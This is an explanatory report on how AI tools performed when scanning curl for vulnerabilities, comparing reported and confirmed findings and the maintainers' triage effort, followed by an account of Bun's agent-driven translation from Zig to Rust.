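The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, have published much more about the reports they receive. Curl runs on phones, cars and televisions, and its developers have tested it heavily for years. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos used it to scan 178,000 lines of curl's code for the maintainers. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened to the five vulnerabilities listed as "confirmed" in the resulting report.

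Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his security team spent "a number of hours" on the five reported vulnerabilities. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives that described limitations already covered in curl's documentation. The report also listed about twenty bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

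Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but he considers AI tools in general far better than traditional code analysers. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, so many of the easier bugs were gone before Mythos searched the code.

That can't be the whole explanation, because many vulnerabilities remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18, which people had found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One had been in the program since 2001. In October, the maintainers released another version early to fix one significant flaw, and fixed 21 lesser ones with it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Some of the October flaws may have been in newer code, but the scan evidently missed many others.

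Cloudflare's experience offers a possible reason. According to the scan's notes, subagents read files in parallel while a main session rechecked each possible finding. This setup is closer to the single session that Cloudflare gave up on than to its eight-stage search. The notes also state that the scan covered nearly every part of curl, but an agent can read a file without testing every way it might fail. Stenberg gives no cost or running time for the scan and withholds the name of the person who ran it, so it is hard to tell how thorough it was.

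The second report came from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service, which searches important open-source projects. In November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, far more than the first report contained. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last claim had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

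Stenberg filed the reports over several days to avoid overloading the team, and the maintainers worked through them one by one. He complains that the reports were too long. Some of the proposed patches were nearly right, but a person still had to work out the fix for most bugs. Eleven remained open when he wrote. He doesn't give the total hours, and he doesn't think Anthropic has said exactly which model the service uses.

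### What a count of findings leaves out

These cases show how little a number of findings means without the number that turned out to be right:

| Search | Reported vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Human triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2, 19 projects | 41 | 26 (63%) | Not given |
| curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | "A number of hours" |
| curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | Several days; hours not given |
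| Cloudflare, 50+ repositories | Not given | Not given | Not given |

In the November scan, AI reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, of which five were confirmed. If each report took two hours to assess, the maintainers would have spent 90 hours on them, or 18 hours per confirmed vulnerability. With a confirmation rate of 63%, that would fall to about three hours.

The percentages aren't fully comparable either, because maintainers use different standards. curl treats a report whose risk falls below "low" as an ordinary bug, according to Stenberg's account of the project's labels. Its maintainers raised the threshold for "low" during 2026, so they might have confirmed more of the November reports if they had received them a year earlier. A report needs only an acknowledgement to count toward FuzzingBrain V2's figure.

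Even for a single set of reports, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. Of OSS-Scanner's 45 reports, 89% described something that was not a vulnerability, but 41 identified something worth fixing, so the error rate by that measure was only 9%. Stenberg reasonably says that the reports were high in quality but that OSS-Scanner labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

Cloudflare saw more false positives in languages such as C and C++, where a program manages its own memory, than in languages that prevent most memory errors. An error rate measured mainly on one kind of language may therefore be misleading for the other.

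False reports also do much less harm in a contest than in practice, where a volunteer maintainer has to read each one in full. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system with half of its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its score on that challenge. This encouraged teams to try new methods, but accuracy could still affect the ranking. Theori, a security company, lost second place because of its penalties.

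A high confirmation rate has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show what a search missed. A tool that reports one real bug and overlooks 20 others still scores 100%. When organisers plant the bugs, they know the total and can count the misses. On real code, the best check is to see what other people find later, as happened with curl.

### Translating Bun into Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Until 2026, most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust, another language, can detect many such mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December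 2025.

The translation took 11 days, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He ran about 50 workflows, each of which gave agents a series of tasks and had other agents review the results. He supervised the project and split it across many separate runs, so no single agent worked alone for 11 days.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a second document. After agents reviewed both documents and Sumner read them, he tried the method on three files.

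The full translation covered 1,448 files. For each one, an agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections. The first attempt went wrong within minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code undid each other's changes. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible, then divided the work among four copies with 16 agents each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the writing took about two days. Nothing compiled at first, and agents needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors.

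The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed memory that the library still needed. The code compiled, but a reviewer noticed that the program would use the memory after freeing it and then free it a second time.

Bun also had an unusually good automated test suite, with about a million individual checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading their output. When he found a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand.

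Dividing the work kept each piece small. The average file had about 370 lines, and the agents could copy from the original. The project shows that agents may be able to do a year of a team's work if someone can split it into short tasks with clear checks. It is weaker evidence that an agent could plan and complete a year-long task by itself.

There is little evidence on later defects. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's claim that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a version of Bun newer than the latest public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had put the new code into use. But an absence of complaints is a poor measure of quality, especially as Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features. Comparing user-reported bugs in the Zig and Rust versions over several months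 would be much more informative.

One success shows that such a project is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The formula used for AISI's network gives a lower bound of only 5% on the success rate after one success in one attempt, and even that assumes the project was chosen at random. Sumner chose a program he knew extremely well, and he had early access to the model. A developer whose translation had failed would also have had less reason to write about it.

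Stenberg doubts that such translations are worth much. In the autumn of 2026, someone used agents to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, at a claimed cost of $8,600. Stenberg argues that this was possible because curl's code, documentation and tests already specify exactly what the program should do. During the roughly three weeks of work, curl's maintainers fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the copy has none of those fixes.

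Bun avoids this problem because its own developers made the translation and will maintain it. They may also have more to gain from Rust than curl's maintainers do, since memory errors were a large part of Bun's trouble. Stenberg estimates that a language like Rust would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers had confirmed in 2026 by November.
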